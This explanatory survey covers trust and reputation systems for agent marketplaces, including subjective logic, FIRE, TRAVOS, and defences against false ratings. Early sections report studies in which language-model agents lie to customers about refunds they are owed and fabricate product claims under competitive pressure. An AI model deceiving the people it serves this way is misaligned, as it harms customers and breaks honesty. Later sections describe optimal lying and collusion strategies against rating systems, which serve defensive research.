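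A deposit can make fraud unprofitable immediately, rather than through lost sales later. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller earned 6 by passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality sale. Sellers could attach a warrant backed by a deposit of 8, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A seller who lied under warrant therefore earned 6 if the lie stood and −2 if a challenge succeeded, so lying paid less on average than honesty if buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of such lies.

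Letting sellers offer warrants cut counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run and raised both sellers' profits and buyers' benefits. But when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, counterfeit sales were about the same with warrants as without. Each figure averages only five runs. Honest sellers have to tie up money in deposits, and they would face a further risk if checks mistook honest claims for false ones, which never happened in the simulation.

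### Lies to customers who trust the agent

A false claim by a language-model agent may be a mistake rather than a lie. KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), checks for mistakes before it counts a false claim as a lie. Its 112 customer-service cases cover areas such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them, the written rules entitle the customer to a remedy. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse.

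Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. It then serves a simulated customer under one of three conditions: no conflicting incentive, a private business incentive to deny the remedy, or an explicit instruction to deceive. The benchmark scores a case for deception only if the customer is owed something and the model correctly said so beforehand.

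The customer starts with trust of 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85, and checks the agent's claims less often the more it trusts the agent. Trust falls by 0.10 + 0.45 × trust if the customer catches a lie, and rises by 0.01 if a lie goes undetected. A case without a lie or a challenge raises trust by 0.10 × trust × (1 − trust), or by more if the agent tells the customer about the remedy. A lie caught at 0.85 reduces trust to 0.37, and returning to 0.85 takes about 23 ordinary cases.

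The next table averages results for the 11 of 18 tested models that lied in at least 20% of cases under the incentive alone when customer trust was low. The success and detection rates are shares of the lies told. In most areas, a lie succeeds only if the customer neither detects it nor gets the remedy.

| Condition | Starting trust | Cases with a lie | Lies that succeeded | Lies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
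| Incentive only | 0.20 | 38% | 18% | 72% |
| Incentive only | 0.50 | 39% | 25% | 62% |
| Incentive only | 0.85 | 37% | 58% | 32% |
| Told to deceive | 0.20 | 92% | 5% | 95% |
| Told to deceive | 0.50 | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| Told to deceive | 0.85 | 91% | 43% | 57% |

Across all 18 models, the lie rate was about 24% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction, again at every level of trust. Under the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases. Without a conflicting incentive, the lie rate was at most 2.1% for every model for which the paper reports this control.

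With the incentive alone, the 11 models successfully deceived customers in about 7% of cases at low trust and 21% at high trust. This increase is partly a result of the design, because the researchers programmed trusting customers to check less. The rate of lying stayed steady, which is more informative. But this doesn't show that agents would ignore a chance to exploit trust, because the benchmark never shows them the customer's trust value and they could judge it only from the conversation.

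### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

A marketplace often can't check what its sellers claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated market built from real product catalogues. Language-model merchants saw their rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, then wrote their own listings. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added claims that the product's full record did not support.

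Under competitive pressure, merchants fabricated attributes at rates of 63 to 80%, even though they were instructed to claim only genuine ones. The researchers then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a reputation penalty helped much, and only with two of the four models. Under pressure to win sales, it cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

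Yang and colleagues' penalty, CARP, uses only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. With descriptive names in place of their symbols, the rule is:

penalty = strength × (1 + slope × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − tolerance)

new reputation = reputation + recovery × (1 − reputation) − penalty

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and sellers with low reputations sell less. The tolerance prevents mistaken complaints from hurting honest sellers. Yang and colleagues set it at 0.075, which is 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints (0.05).

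The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so those it misleads are less likely to notice and complain. Yang and colleagues assume that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. They therefore set the slope at 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large at the highest reputation as at the lowest.

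CARP gave the best combined result for consumers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under Beta, moving-average and change-detection rules, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. When CARP was used without its tolerance, they kept 89%.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants claimed, so it protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. To change the claims, Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a note added to a merchant's prompt after its reputation falls. The note tells the merchant to reverse its latest change but doesn't mention honesty. With a version that had no memory, merchants started fabricating again when their reputations recovered. A version that kept the note in the prompt reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in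 the other two. A neutral note of similar length, shown at the same times, had almost no effect.

A platform that wants to copy these results has to make several assumptions:

- Honest sellers are the largest group, so that the platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints.
- Misled buyers complain clearly more often than satisfied ones.
- The platform knows how quickly detection weakens as reputation rises. It can't learn this from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled.
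- Merchants accept SPARC. The researchers controlled the merchants' prompts, but a marketplace usually doesn't control the prompts of agents that belong to other companies.

The tolerance also lets a careful seller mislead some buyers without losing reputation. Suppose misled buyers complain 92% of the time about a seller with the lowest reputation and 20% of the time about one with the highest, which matches the assumed ratio. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the low-reputation seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers without penalty, and the high-reputation seller about 17%. The slope adds no penalty within these limits because it multiplies an excess of zero. Merchants that the researchers told to exploit the tolerance exceeded it and lost reputation, but an agent that could calculate the limit would stay within it.

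### Showing agents each other's records

A visible record of broken promises might directly deter lying. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues tested this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), using a game in which 20 GPT-5-mini agents attacked each other and used up a shared biosphere. Each turn, agents told their neighbours whom they planned to attack next, if anyone. In some runs, they could also see how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

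The record barely changed the overall lie rate or the number of attacks, but the groups did better. The share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when the agents had no explicit permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they did. The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out, killing everyone, fell from 13% to zero.

The record reduced "backstabbing" (promising peace and then attacking), but this made up at most about 2% of announcements. In most lies, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. A single truthfulness score counts an empty threat as heavily as a betrayal, although the agent that received the threat may be better off.

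Such a record also can't distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, distinguished the two by having agents write a private plan before each public announcement. They tested three models in six repeated games. In the games where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the broken announcements were lies the agents had already planned in private. A model's honesty could vary by game. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never broke its word in one game but did so 62% of the time in another.

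Even a planned lie may do no harm. In one of the games, five diners split the bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 they would have earned if everyone had always ordered the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents would get almost the same score on a record of truthfulness, because they broke 97% of their announcements, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned only 2.00.

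## Combining reports from other agents

A Buyer with few purchases of its own can ask the three Witnesses about Seller 1. We assume for now that they report honestly, but one has bought from the Seller many times and another hardly at all. The Buyer has to weaken each report according to how much it trusts the Witness, merge the weakened reports and add its own experience.

### Opinions that leave room for ignorance

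If a Witness reports 0.5, the Buyer can't tell whether the figure reflects fifty good and fifty bad deliveries or no deliveries at all. Subjective logic, which Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), replaces the single number with an *opinion* made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability the agent would assume without evidence. After r good and s bad deliveries,

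belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected value = belief + a × uncertainty

Seven good deliveries and one bad one give the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With a = 0.5, its expected value is 0.8, which matches the Beta formula. An agent can also recover the counts from an opinion, since r = 2 × belief / uncertainty and s = 2 × disbelief / uncertainty.

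Three good deliveries and no bad ones give (0.6, 0, 0.4), which also has an expected value of 0.8 but is based on less evidence. An opinion with no uncertainty would require unlimited evidence, and Jøsang considers such opinions defensible only in idealised cases. Uncertainty here depends only on the number of deliveries, unlike Wang and Singh's certainty.

### Weakening and merging reports

Suppose the Buyer's opinion of a Witness as a source is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The Witness has had 16 good deliveries and 2 bad ones from Seller 1, so its opinion of the Seller is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The standard discounting rule, as given by Jøsang, Marsh and Pope in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (2006), multiplies the Witness's belief and disbelief by the Buyer's belief in the Witness:

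belief = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

disbelief = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

uncertainty = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The Buyer's disbelief in the Witness adds to its uncertainty about the Seller, because an uninformed Witness gives the Buyer no reason to distrust the Seller. With a = 0.5, the expected value falls from 0.85 to 0.745.

Converted back into counts, the discounted opinion is worth about 3.0 good deliveries and 0.4 bad ones, compared with the original 18 deliveries. The Buyer's doubts about the Witness alone add 0.3 to the uncertainty, so the report can never count for more than 4.7 deliveries, even if the Witness has made a thousand purchases. This limit makes sense if the Witness may know nothing, but less so if the Witness just misjudges an occasional delivery, since a long record should then count for more. Encyclopedia's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that applies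 the weight to the evidence instead. A weight of 0.7 would leave 11.2 good deliveries and 1.4 bad ones, with an uncertainty of only 0.14.

The Buyer merges independent opinions by adding their counts, in any order. If a second Witness's report produces the same discounted opinion, merging the two gives (0.687, 0.086, 0.227), and uncertainty falls from 0.37 to 0.23. A third such report reduces it to 0.16.

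The Buyer adds its own deliveries without discounting them. If it has had one good delivery and three bad ones, its own record gives a trust of 0.33. Adding the first two Witnesses' reports brings the totals to about 7.1 good and 3.8 bad, which raises trust to 0.63.

Merging reduces uncertainty even when the reports contradict each other. Jøsang and colleagues merge (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and get (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). This result is right if both Witnesses sampled the same mixed stock. If the Seller treats one Witness better than the other, the Buyer should determine which Witness it resembles rather than merge the reports.

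### One source counted twice

Adding counts is wrong when the reports share evidence. If the second Witness has never dealt with Seller 1 and just repeats what the first one told it, the Buyer has learned nothing new, and its uncertainty should stay at 0.37.

Jøsang and colleagues show how this error can grow in a group of seven agents who all trust each other equally. The first agent forms the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) about a claim. Each later agent merges the reports from all earlier agents and passes the result on. The seventh agent ends up with (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), so it is less uncertain than the only agent with any evidence. If it had counted only the first agent's report, it would have reached (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). Loops that return an opinion to its originator exaggerate it further.

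Jøsang and colleagues average the counts instead of adding them when reports are based on the same observations. When the observations are only partly shared, they average the shared part and add the rest. Suppose two Witnesses each report 16 good deliveries and 2 bad ones, and half of each record describes the same deliveries. Before any discounting, the merged record is 24 good and 3 bad, compared with 32 and 4 if the records were independent. The Buyer has to know how much the records overlap to use this method, and Jøsang and colleagues admit that this is difficult to find out.

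A Buyer that knows who passed information to whom can simplify the network before merging reports. An existing method removes the most uncertain paths until subjective logic's operators can handle the remaining network. Because this might lose information, Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* compares it with a method that splits shared links and keeps every path. The two methods produced equal results in the paper's simulation.

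### How trust should fade along a chain

A Witness may know the Seller only through another Witness. If the Buyer's trust in the first Witness and the first Witness's trust in the second are both (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the standard rule reduces a reported belief of 0.8 to 0.39. A third such link reduces it to 0.27 and raises uncertainty to 0.69. The expected value is then 0.62, fairly close to the 0.5 that the Buyer would assume without a report.

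Researchers disagree about whether trust should fade in this way. Jøsang and colleagues set out three rules, which differ in how they treat distrust and uncertainty about a Witness. The table shows each rule applied to the report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), first from the trusted Witness and then from a Witness the Buyer rates at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

| Rule | Trusted Witness | Distrusted Witness |
|---|---|---|
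| A distrusted Witness knows nothing | (0.56, 0.07, 0.37) | (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) |
| A distrusted Witness says the opposite of what it thinks | (0.57, 0.15, 0.28) | (0.16, 0.65, 0.19) |
| The expected value of trust is the discount, with a = 0.5 | (0.64, 0.08, 0.28) | (0.120, 0.015, 0.865) |

Under the second rule, praise from a distrusted Witness counts as evidence against the Seller. The rule follows the principle that an enemy's enemy is a friend, and Jøsang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense over longer chains.

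Jøsang and colleagues illustrate the third rule with a stranger who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks a passer-by to recommend a mechanic. The stranger has no evidence about the passer-by, so the first two rules give the recommendation no weight. The third uses the town's base rate of honesty. But if that rate is 0.99 and the passer-by is certain, the stranger ends up with a belief of 0.99 on the word of an unknown person. Jøsang and colleagues therefore suggest using this rule only for the last link in a chain.

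They call the first rule safe and conservative, but leave the choice open because trust along a chain is a psychological phenomenon that nobody can observe objectively. A Buyer of sensors can record which rule best predicts the deliveries it later receives, without having to reproduce human intuition.

The meaning of distrust also matters when an agent doubts a source only in a particular situation. In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) describe an analyst who relies on a sensor that tends to fail after sandstorms and has just sent a reading after one. They argue that full confidence in the context should leave trust unchanged, full disbelief should produce full disbelief, complete uncertainty should produce complete uncertainty, and belief should never rise above its original level. They report that none of eleven existing operators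 meets all four requirements, and they construct a new one. Discounting the analyst's trust by the analyst's confidence in the context fails only the second requirement, because it turns a strong reason to expect a false reading into uncertainty.

### Regret and FIRE

Subjective logic provides rules for combining opinions, but a working agent also needs to decide where to get them. Regret (also written ReGreT), a model by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra, uses four sources:

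- Direct trust is the average of the agent's own ratings of a partner, with more weight on recent ones.
- Witness reputation combines other agents' ratings. Fuzzy rules set their weights according to social ties, so a report from a Witness that cooperates closely with the Seller counts for little.
- Neighbourhood reputation is based on the reputations of agents connected to the Seller.
- System reputation is a default value for the Seller's role.

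Regret attaches a reliability to direct trust. With n ratings, and m as the number that makes a relationship close,

reliability = sin(π × n / (2 × m)) × (1 − average deviation of the ratings)

The sine term stays at 1 once n reaches m. With m = 10, five ratings that deviate from their average by 0.2 give 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.57.

To limit double counting, an agent using Regret divides the social network into connected groups and asks one representative from each. Huynh objects that this can discard a report that nobody else could have given, and that no experiment supports the method. Regret also doesn't specify how an agent would get the map of the social network that it needs for both witness and neighbourhood reputation.

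Huynh's model, FIRE, has four components: interaction trust from direct experience, role-based trust from rules written by the agent's owner, witness reputation, and certified reputation from the provider's references. One such role-based rule is that an ordinary seller delivers slightly lower quality than agreed, with an expected rating of −0.2 and an influence of 0.3.

FIRE finds Witnesses through referrals. In the experiments, a consumer asked the two acquaintances most likely to know the provider. An acquaintance with no ratings of the provider named two others to ask, and referrals could continue for up to five links. The chain only locates the Witness, which then sends its own first-hand ratings, so FIRE doesn't have to reduce trust at each link. Huynh argues that using only first-hand ratings also avoids double counting. It does prevent an agent from counting a rumour twice, but two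 Witnesses may still have received sensors from the same faulty batch, so their ratings may not be independent.

Each component averages its ratings, which run from −1 to 1, using a weight for each. With the settings in the experiments, the weight of a rating from experience, a Witness or a referee halves every five rounds. A component's reliability is

reliability = (1 − 0.5^(sum of weights)) × (1 − average deviation / 2)

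FIRE then combines the components:

overall trust = sum of (coefficient × reliability × trust) / sum of (coefficient × reliability)

The coefficients were 1 for both interaction trust and role-based trust, 0.5 for witness reputation and 0.25 for certified reputation. Suppose the Buyer has a new rating of 0.2 and one of 0.8 from five rounds ago, while Witnesses supply four new ratings of 0.8.

| Component | Trust | Reliability | Coefficient × reliability |
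|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Witness | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The overall value is (0.56 × 0.40 + 0.47 × 0.80) / (0.56 + 0.47) = 0.58. The Buyer's two ratings count slightly more than the Witnesses' four because the Buyer's ratings have a higher coefficient. Huynh set the coefficients by hand, but an extension of FIRE adjusts them based on how accurate each component has been.

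### FIRE's main experiment

Huynh compared FIRE with SPORAS, which keeps one central score per provider, and with choosing providers at random. The comparison used the same simulated market as the testing of references, again with honest agents. The market had 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic providers. Each purchase gave the consumer a utility between −10 and 10, and quality declined for consumers outside a provider's normal range.

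| Purchase | SPORAS | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| 2nd | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 5th | 3.53 | 5.06 |
| 10th | 3.62 | 5.53 |

Random choice averaged about −1. FIRE's advantage over SPORAS was about 40% when measured from that baseline. FIRE also used far fewer ratings, averaging 3.3 per evaluation after ten rounds, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. Huynh attributes the advantage to the extra weight FIRE gives to direct experience. A central score mixes ratings from near and distant customers, who receive different quality from the same provider.

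FIRE's early lead probably depends more on references than on witness reports. Without references, FIRE learned much more slowly and earned less on each of the first ten purchases than SPORAS did here. Consumers that used witness reports alongside direct experience still outperformed those that relied on direct experience alone.

FIRE also performed better than SPORAS when conditions changed. When providers could switch to a completely different level of performance, consumers using FIRE still earned about 4 per purchase, while SPORAS lost most of its advantage over random choice. When providers and consumers also joined, left and moved around, consumers using FIRE still earned between 4 and 5. These results support keeping direct experience separate from other agents' reports, but FIRE was compared with only one other trust model, SPORAS, which doesn't separate them.

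### Honest reports that mislead

An honest, well-informed Witness can still give the Buyer bad advice if the two weigh criteria differently. Suppose Seller 1 scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for price. A Witness that gives speed a weight of 0.8 and price 0.2 rates the Seller at 0.78. The Buyer, with those weights reversed, would rate it at 0.42. Discounting the report only moves the Buyer's estimate towards its base rate. The Buyer needs the Witness's separate scores for speed and price so that it can apply its own weights.

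Agents may also use the same words differently. *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which "bad" delivery means "late" to one agent and "very late" to another. Agents can also have expectations that the contract doesn't mention. A plain box that satisfied every Witness may disappoint a buyer from a country where sellers normally gift-wrap their goods.

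One remedy is for agents to exchange separate ratings for each aspect of a deal, which Regret allows. In one example, an agent calculates its rating of a "good seller" by giving delivery date a weight of 0.2, price 0.2 and quality 0.6. If the Buyer receives the separate ratings, it can apply its own weights, as long as the agents agree on what the aspects mean and the Witness has recorded the ones the Buyer cares about.

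### Arguing about priorities

In *Personalizing Communication about Trust*, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer (2012) let agents discuss how they reached their evaluations. Their method builds on AdapTrust, a system in which an agent's goals and beliefs determine which criteria matter most in its trust model. For example, an agent that needs a bicycle urgently puts delivery time above price.

The dialogue starts when one agent asks another for a recommendation. In the paper's example, the adviser gives Jim a trust value of 5, based on a direct impression of 5 and a reputation of 1. The seeker puts the same inputs into its own model. If that model averages them, it gets 3, so the seeker asks why the adviser's result is different. The adviser answers that it puts direct impressions above reputation. The seeker then recalculates with that priority:

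1. If it still can't reproduce the 5, the two models work too differently, and it rejects the recommendation.
2. If it can, the disagreement is about the priority. The seeker can ask for the reason, which here is that reputation rests on hearsay and agents lie. It can then adopt the priority, dispute the belief behind it or give up.
3. Alternatively, the seeker can propose its own priority. The adviser may adopt it temporarily, just to calculate an evaluation that suits the seeker.

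After any change, the agents start again to check that they now agree.

Koster and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 20 buyers and 40 sellers. Some buyers gave most weight to quality, some to price and some to delivery time. After 40 rounds of purchases, a newcomer that valued quality had to judge all the sellers using only the buyers' reports. The researchers compared its judgements with those it would have formed by dealing with the sellers itself.

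When each buyer could deal with only 20% of the sellers, personalised evaluations were slightly over 20% more accurate than an earlier argumentation method, which could only accept or reject each report. When buyers knew many sellers, both methods were nearly perfect, because the newcomer could discard reports from buyers with different priorities and still have enough left.

The experiment favoured personalisation in one respect. The researchers programmed buyers that valued quality to persuade those that valued price, rather than simulating their arguments about beliefs. The newcomer always valued quality, so it could persuade advisers that might otherwise have resisted. The method also depends on Witnesses being honest, since a Buyer that explains its priorities reveals to a dishonest Witness which false claims would be most persuasive.

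## False reports and the defences against them

Witnesses may have reasons to lie about a Seller. False praise, known as ballot-stuffing, usually comes from the Seller's friends or accounts it controls. False blame, or bad-mouthing, usually comes from the Seller's rivals. Witnesses collude when they coordinate their false reports, for example by all praising the same Seller.

Invented ratings have the most effect on a record that has few ratings. The table uses the Beta formula to show how five invented ratings change four records of honest ratings.

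| Honest record | Trust | With 5 false good ratings | With 5 false bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good, 2 bad | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Raising the second record to 0.73 would take 85 false good ratings. The third row shows that false blame hurts a good Seller more than false praise helps it.

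A single Witness can have the same effect by exaggerating how many deliveries it has seen. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives an example that starts with a trust of 0.66, based on about 800 outcomes. A report of about 200 good and 200 bad outcomes lowers it to 0.61, but one of about 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51. The Buyer therefore needs a way to judge the reports before it adds up the counts.

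### Dropping ratings far from the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska extended the Beta Reputation System with a filter that discards ratings far from the average. The filter relies on a clear majority of Witnesses being honest and having had similar experiences.

Suppose only 20% of a Seller's batches are good, and ten Witnesses each report on ten deliveries. Honest Witnesses report 2 good and 8 bad, while liars report 10 good. With three liars, adding all the counts gives a trust of 0.44. Once the filter drops the liars, trust falls to 0.21, close to the truth. With seven liars, the unfiltered trust is 0.75. The filter then drops the three honest Witnesses instead, and trust rises to 0.99.

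Liars can easily be in the majority when a Seller is new. Teacy and colleagues point out that if nobody has dealt with the Seller yet, the only agents offering opinions are those with a reason to lie. The filter can also discard an honest Buyer's warning as an outlier, for example when a Seller serves nine Buyers well and always cheats the tenth.

### Lowering the weight of Witnesses that were wrong

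In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) compare each Witness's testimony with what the Buyer later experiences. This works even if most Witnesses lie, but the Buyer has to deal with some of the Sellers the Witnesses describe.

Each Witness starts with a weight of 1 and reports its belief, disbelief and uncertainty about a Seller. The Buyer discounts the report by this weight, as in subjective logic's standard rule. After dealing with the Seller and rating it from 0 to 1, the Buyer updates the weight:

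predicted rating = (belief + uncertainty) / (1 + uncertainty)

new weight = old weight × (1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 2)

The 2 comes from one possible setting of the penalty. If a Witness reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), its predicted rating is 0.82. If the Buyer's actual rating is 0.1, the Witness's weight falls to 0.64. If the Witness then made the same report again, the Buyer would treat it as (0.51, 0.06, 0.42).

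Yu and Singh tested three kinds of lie in a simulation with 100 agents. Ten agents reversed their ratings, so that 0.9 became 0.1. Ten exaggerated upwards and ten downwards, by small amounts that turned a true 0.5 into 0.55 or 0.44. The average weight given to the agents that reversed their ratings fell to about 0.2 after 5,000 cycles, while honest agents' weights hardly changed. The average error in predicted ratings fell from about 0.3 at the start to below 0.05 after 8,000 cycles. Asking six Witnesses instead of one helped much less, reducing the error at 5,000 cycles only from 0.20 to 0.17.

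The formula penalises small exaggerations only lightly, since an error of 0.05 lowers a Witness's weight by only 2.5%. It also never raises a weight, so an honest Witness whose predictions are always off by 0.1, perhaps because the Seller's quality varies, would be down to a weight of 0.36 after twenty reports.

Yu and Singh assume that Witnesses behave consistently, although they expect the method to extend to Witnesses that lie only sometimes. A Witness could still keep its weight high by reporting accurately on a hundred Sellers, and lie only about the Seller that pays it.

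### How TRAVOS shrinks a doubtful report

TRAVOS also learns from the Buyer's own outcomes, but it keeps a separate record for each kind of report. A Buyer using TRAVOS asks Witnesses only if it lacks confidence in its own trust value. Confidence is the probability that the Seller's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of that value.

Suppose the Buyer asks a Witness, which reports 16 good deliveries and 2 bad ones. TRAVOS processes the report in two steps.

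1. It estimates the probability that the report is accurate. The report's Beta value is 17/20 = 0.85, which falls in the highest of five equal ranges, 0.8 to 1. The Buyer looks up every purchase it made after this Witness gave a report in that range. If 9 of those purchases went well and 1 badly, they give a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 2. The share of this distribution between 0.8 and 1 is 0.68, which TRAVOS takes as the probability of accuracy.
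2. It moves the report towards ignorance, represented by a uniform distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. The report's mean and standard deviation each keep 68% of their distance from those values. The mean drops from 0.85 to 0.74, and the standard deviation rises from 0.078 to 0.146. Converted back into counts, the report is worth 5.0 good deliveries and 1.1 bad ones.

The next table shows how the same report would count if the Witness had a different history.

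| Buyer's purchases after similar praise | Probability of accuracy | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.995 | 15.7 good, 2.0 bad |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.68 | 5.0 good, 1.1 bad |
| None | 0.20 | 0.7 good, 0.3 bad |
| 3 good, 7 bad | 0.0002 | Almost nothing |

An unknown Witness therefore has little influence, and a Witness gains little by exaggerating its counts. If the Witness in the second row claimed 1,600 good and 200 bad deliveries, a hundred times as many, its report would count as only 12.6 good and 3.2 bad. The separate ranges also let the Buyer believe a Witness's warnings while ignoring its praise.

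Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the majority filter in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose success rates were spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Consumers had no experience of the providers they judged and relied on 20 sources. Accurate sources reported their true counts, noisy ones added random error, and liars reversed their estimates. Each result was the average of 50 runs.

When some or all of the sources lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the filter. Its error fell as consumers gained experience with the sources, while the filter's error stayed the same. Both methods did better than assuming 0.5 for every provider when half the sources lied, but worse when all of them did, though TRAVOS's error was smaller than the filter's. The filter was slightly more accurate when every source was noisy and consumers had fewer than ten past interactions with each, probably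 because random errors cancel out in an average.

When half the sources lied and consumers had only ten past interactions with each, adding reports to direct experience could temporarily make consumers less accurate. This did not happen with twenty interactions. TRAVOS also assumes that behaviour doesn't change over time. The experiment did not include Yu and Singh's method.

### The attack that reveals least

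The liars in these experiments used simple strategies. If a Buyer knows that a Witness always reverses its answer, the Buyer can reverse it back and use it. TRAVOS learns to ignore such a Witness, but BLADE, another trust model, can learn to reinterpret its reports.

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, therefore measure a report by how much it reduces the Buyer's uncertainty about the truth:

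information = uncertainty before the report − average uncertainty after it

Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit, and four amount to 2 bits. The worst attack is the one whose reports reduce a Buyer's uncertainty the least, even when the Buyer knows the attackers' strategy.

Suppose a Witness has received three deliveries. The number of good ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the Buyer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The Witness has a 50% chance of being honest. How much the Buyer learns from its report depends on what a dishonest Witness would do.

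| Strategy if dishonest | Information in the report |
|---|---|
| Reverse the count, so that 3 becomes 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Always report 3 good deliveries | 0.80 bits |
| Choose one of the three false counts at random | 0.21 bits |

Wang and colleagues prove that a lying Witness best hides its experience by choosing at random among the false counts, as long as the chance of honesty is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of deliveries. At exactly that chance, the report carries no information. The threshold is 25% for three deliveries and 9% for ten, so reports can still be useful when most Witnesses are dishonest.

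Below the limit, dishonest Witnesses have to tell the truth sometimes. If only 10% of Witnesses are honest and everyone has had three deliveries, always lying would make the reported count the least likely to be true. To hide the truth completely, a dishonest Witness has to report the true count one time in six. Wang and colleagues compare this to a card game with one ace, one king and one queen. If Alice holds the king and Bob always lies about his card, she knows he has the ace when he says he has the queen.

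A Buyer can protect itself by assuming the worst attack when it interprets a report. In the three-delivery example, a Buyer that believes a report of 3 good deliveries has a trust of 0.8. Under the worst attack, the true count is 3 with probability 1/2, and 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 each. These counts give Beta values of 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so the weighted average trust is 0.6.

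Wang and colleagues found that this calculation predicted a seller's quality better than TRAVOS, BLADE and a third model, MET, under the worst attack. This was expected, because the calculation assumed the attack they simulated and was given the true share of honest Witnesses. Its better results against 90 other strategies of varying strength are more informative. It also improved TRAVOS and MET even when it used their imperfect estimates of honesty.

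### How strong the usual test attacks are

*Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (2015), by many of the same researchers, applies this measure to colluding Witnesses. Suppose four Witnesses each have a yes-or-no opinion, and two of them collude, but the Buyer doesn't know which two. There are eleven possibilities for any set of four ratings, because it could contain no lies, one lie (in four possible places) or two lies (in six possible pairs). The strongest attack makes all eleven equally likely. Both colluders lie with probability 6/11, only one lies with probability 4/11, and neither lies with probability 1/11. The ratings then carry 0.54 bits of information, compared with 1.42 if both colluders always lie.

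The paper measures the attacks that designers had used to test their own models. The tests of FIRE+, a version of FIRE meant to detect collusion, included 10 honest Witnesses, 20 attackers that praised everyone and 20 that reversed their opinions. When the 10 honest Witnesses face the attackers that praise everyone, the ratings carry 5.8 of a possible 30 bits. Under the strongest attack by 20 colluders, the ratings would carry only 0.03 bits.

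The paper gives 22.5 bits for the attackers that reversed their opinions and concludes that reversal is a much weaker attack than praise. But that figure comes from a base-10 logarithm, and the paper's formula requires base 2. The correct value is 5.2 bits, so reversal is slightly stronger than praise. Both are far weaker than the strongest attack.

A defence that passes only such tests may therefore fail against a more careful attacker. *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information* likewise warns that a model can look accurate in simulated attacks and still be open to manipulation. Comparing two models on an attack chosen by one model's designer is also unfair.

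However, the strongest attack isn't always the most profitable. A Seller's friends want the Buyer to place an order, and if the Buyer believes whatever it hears, plain praise works better than random lies. The analysis also assumes that the Buyer knows how many attackers there are.

Collusion adds little to the strength of an attack on this measure. With 10 attackers among 30 Witnesses, the ratings carry at least 4.34 bits of information if the attackers coordinate and 4.38 if they act independently.

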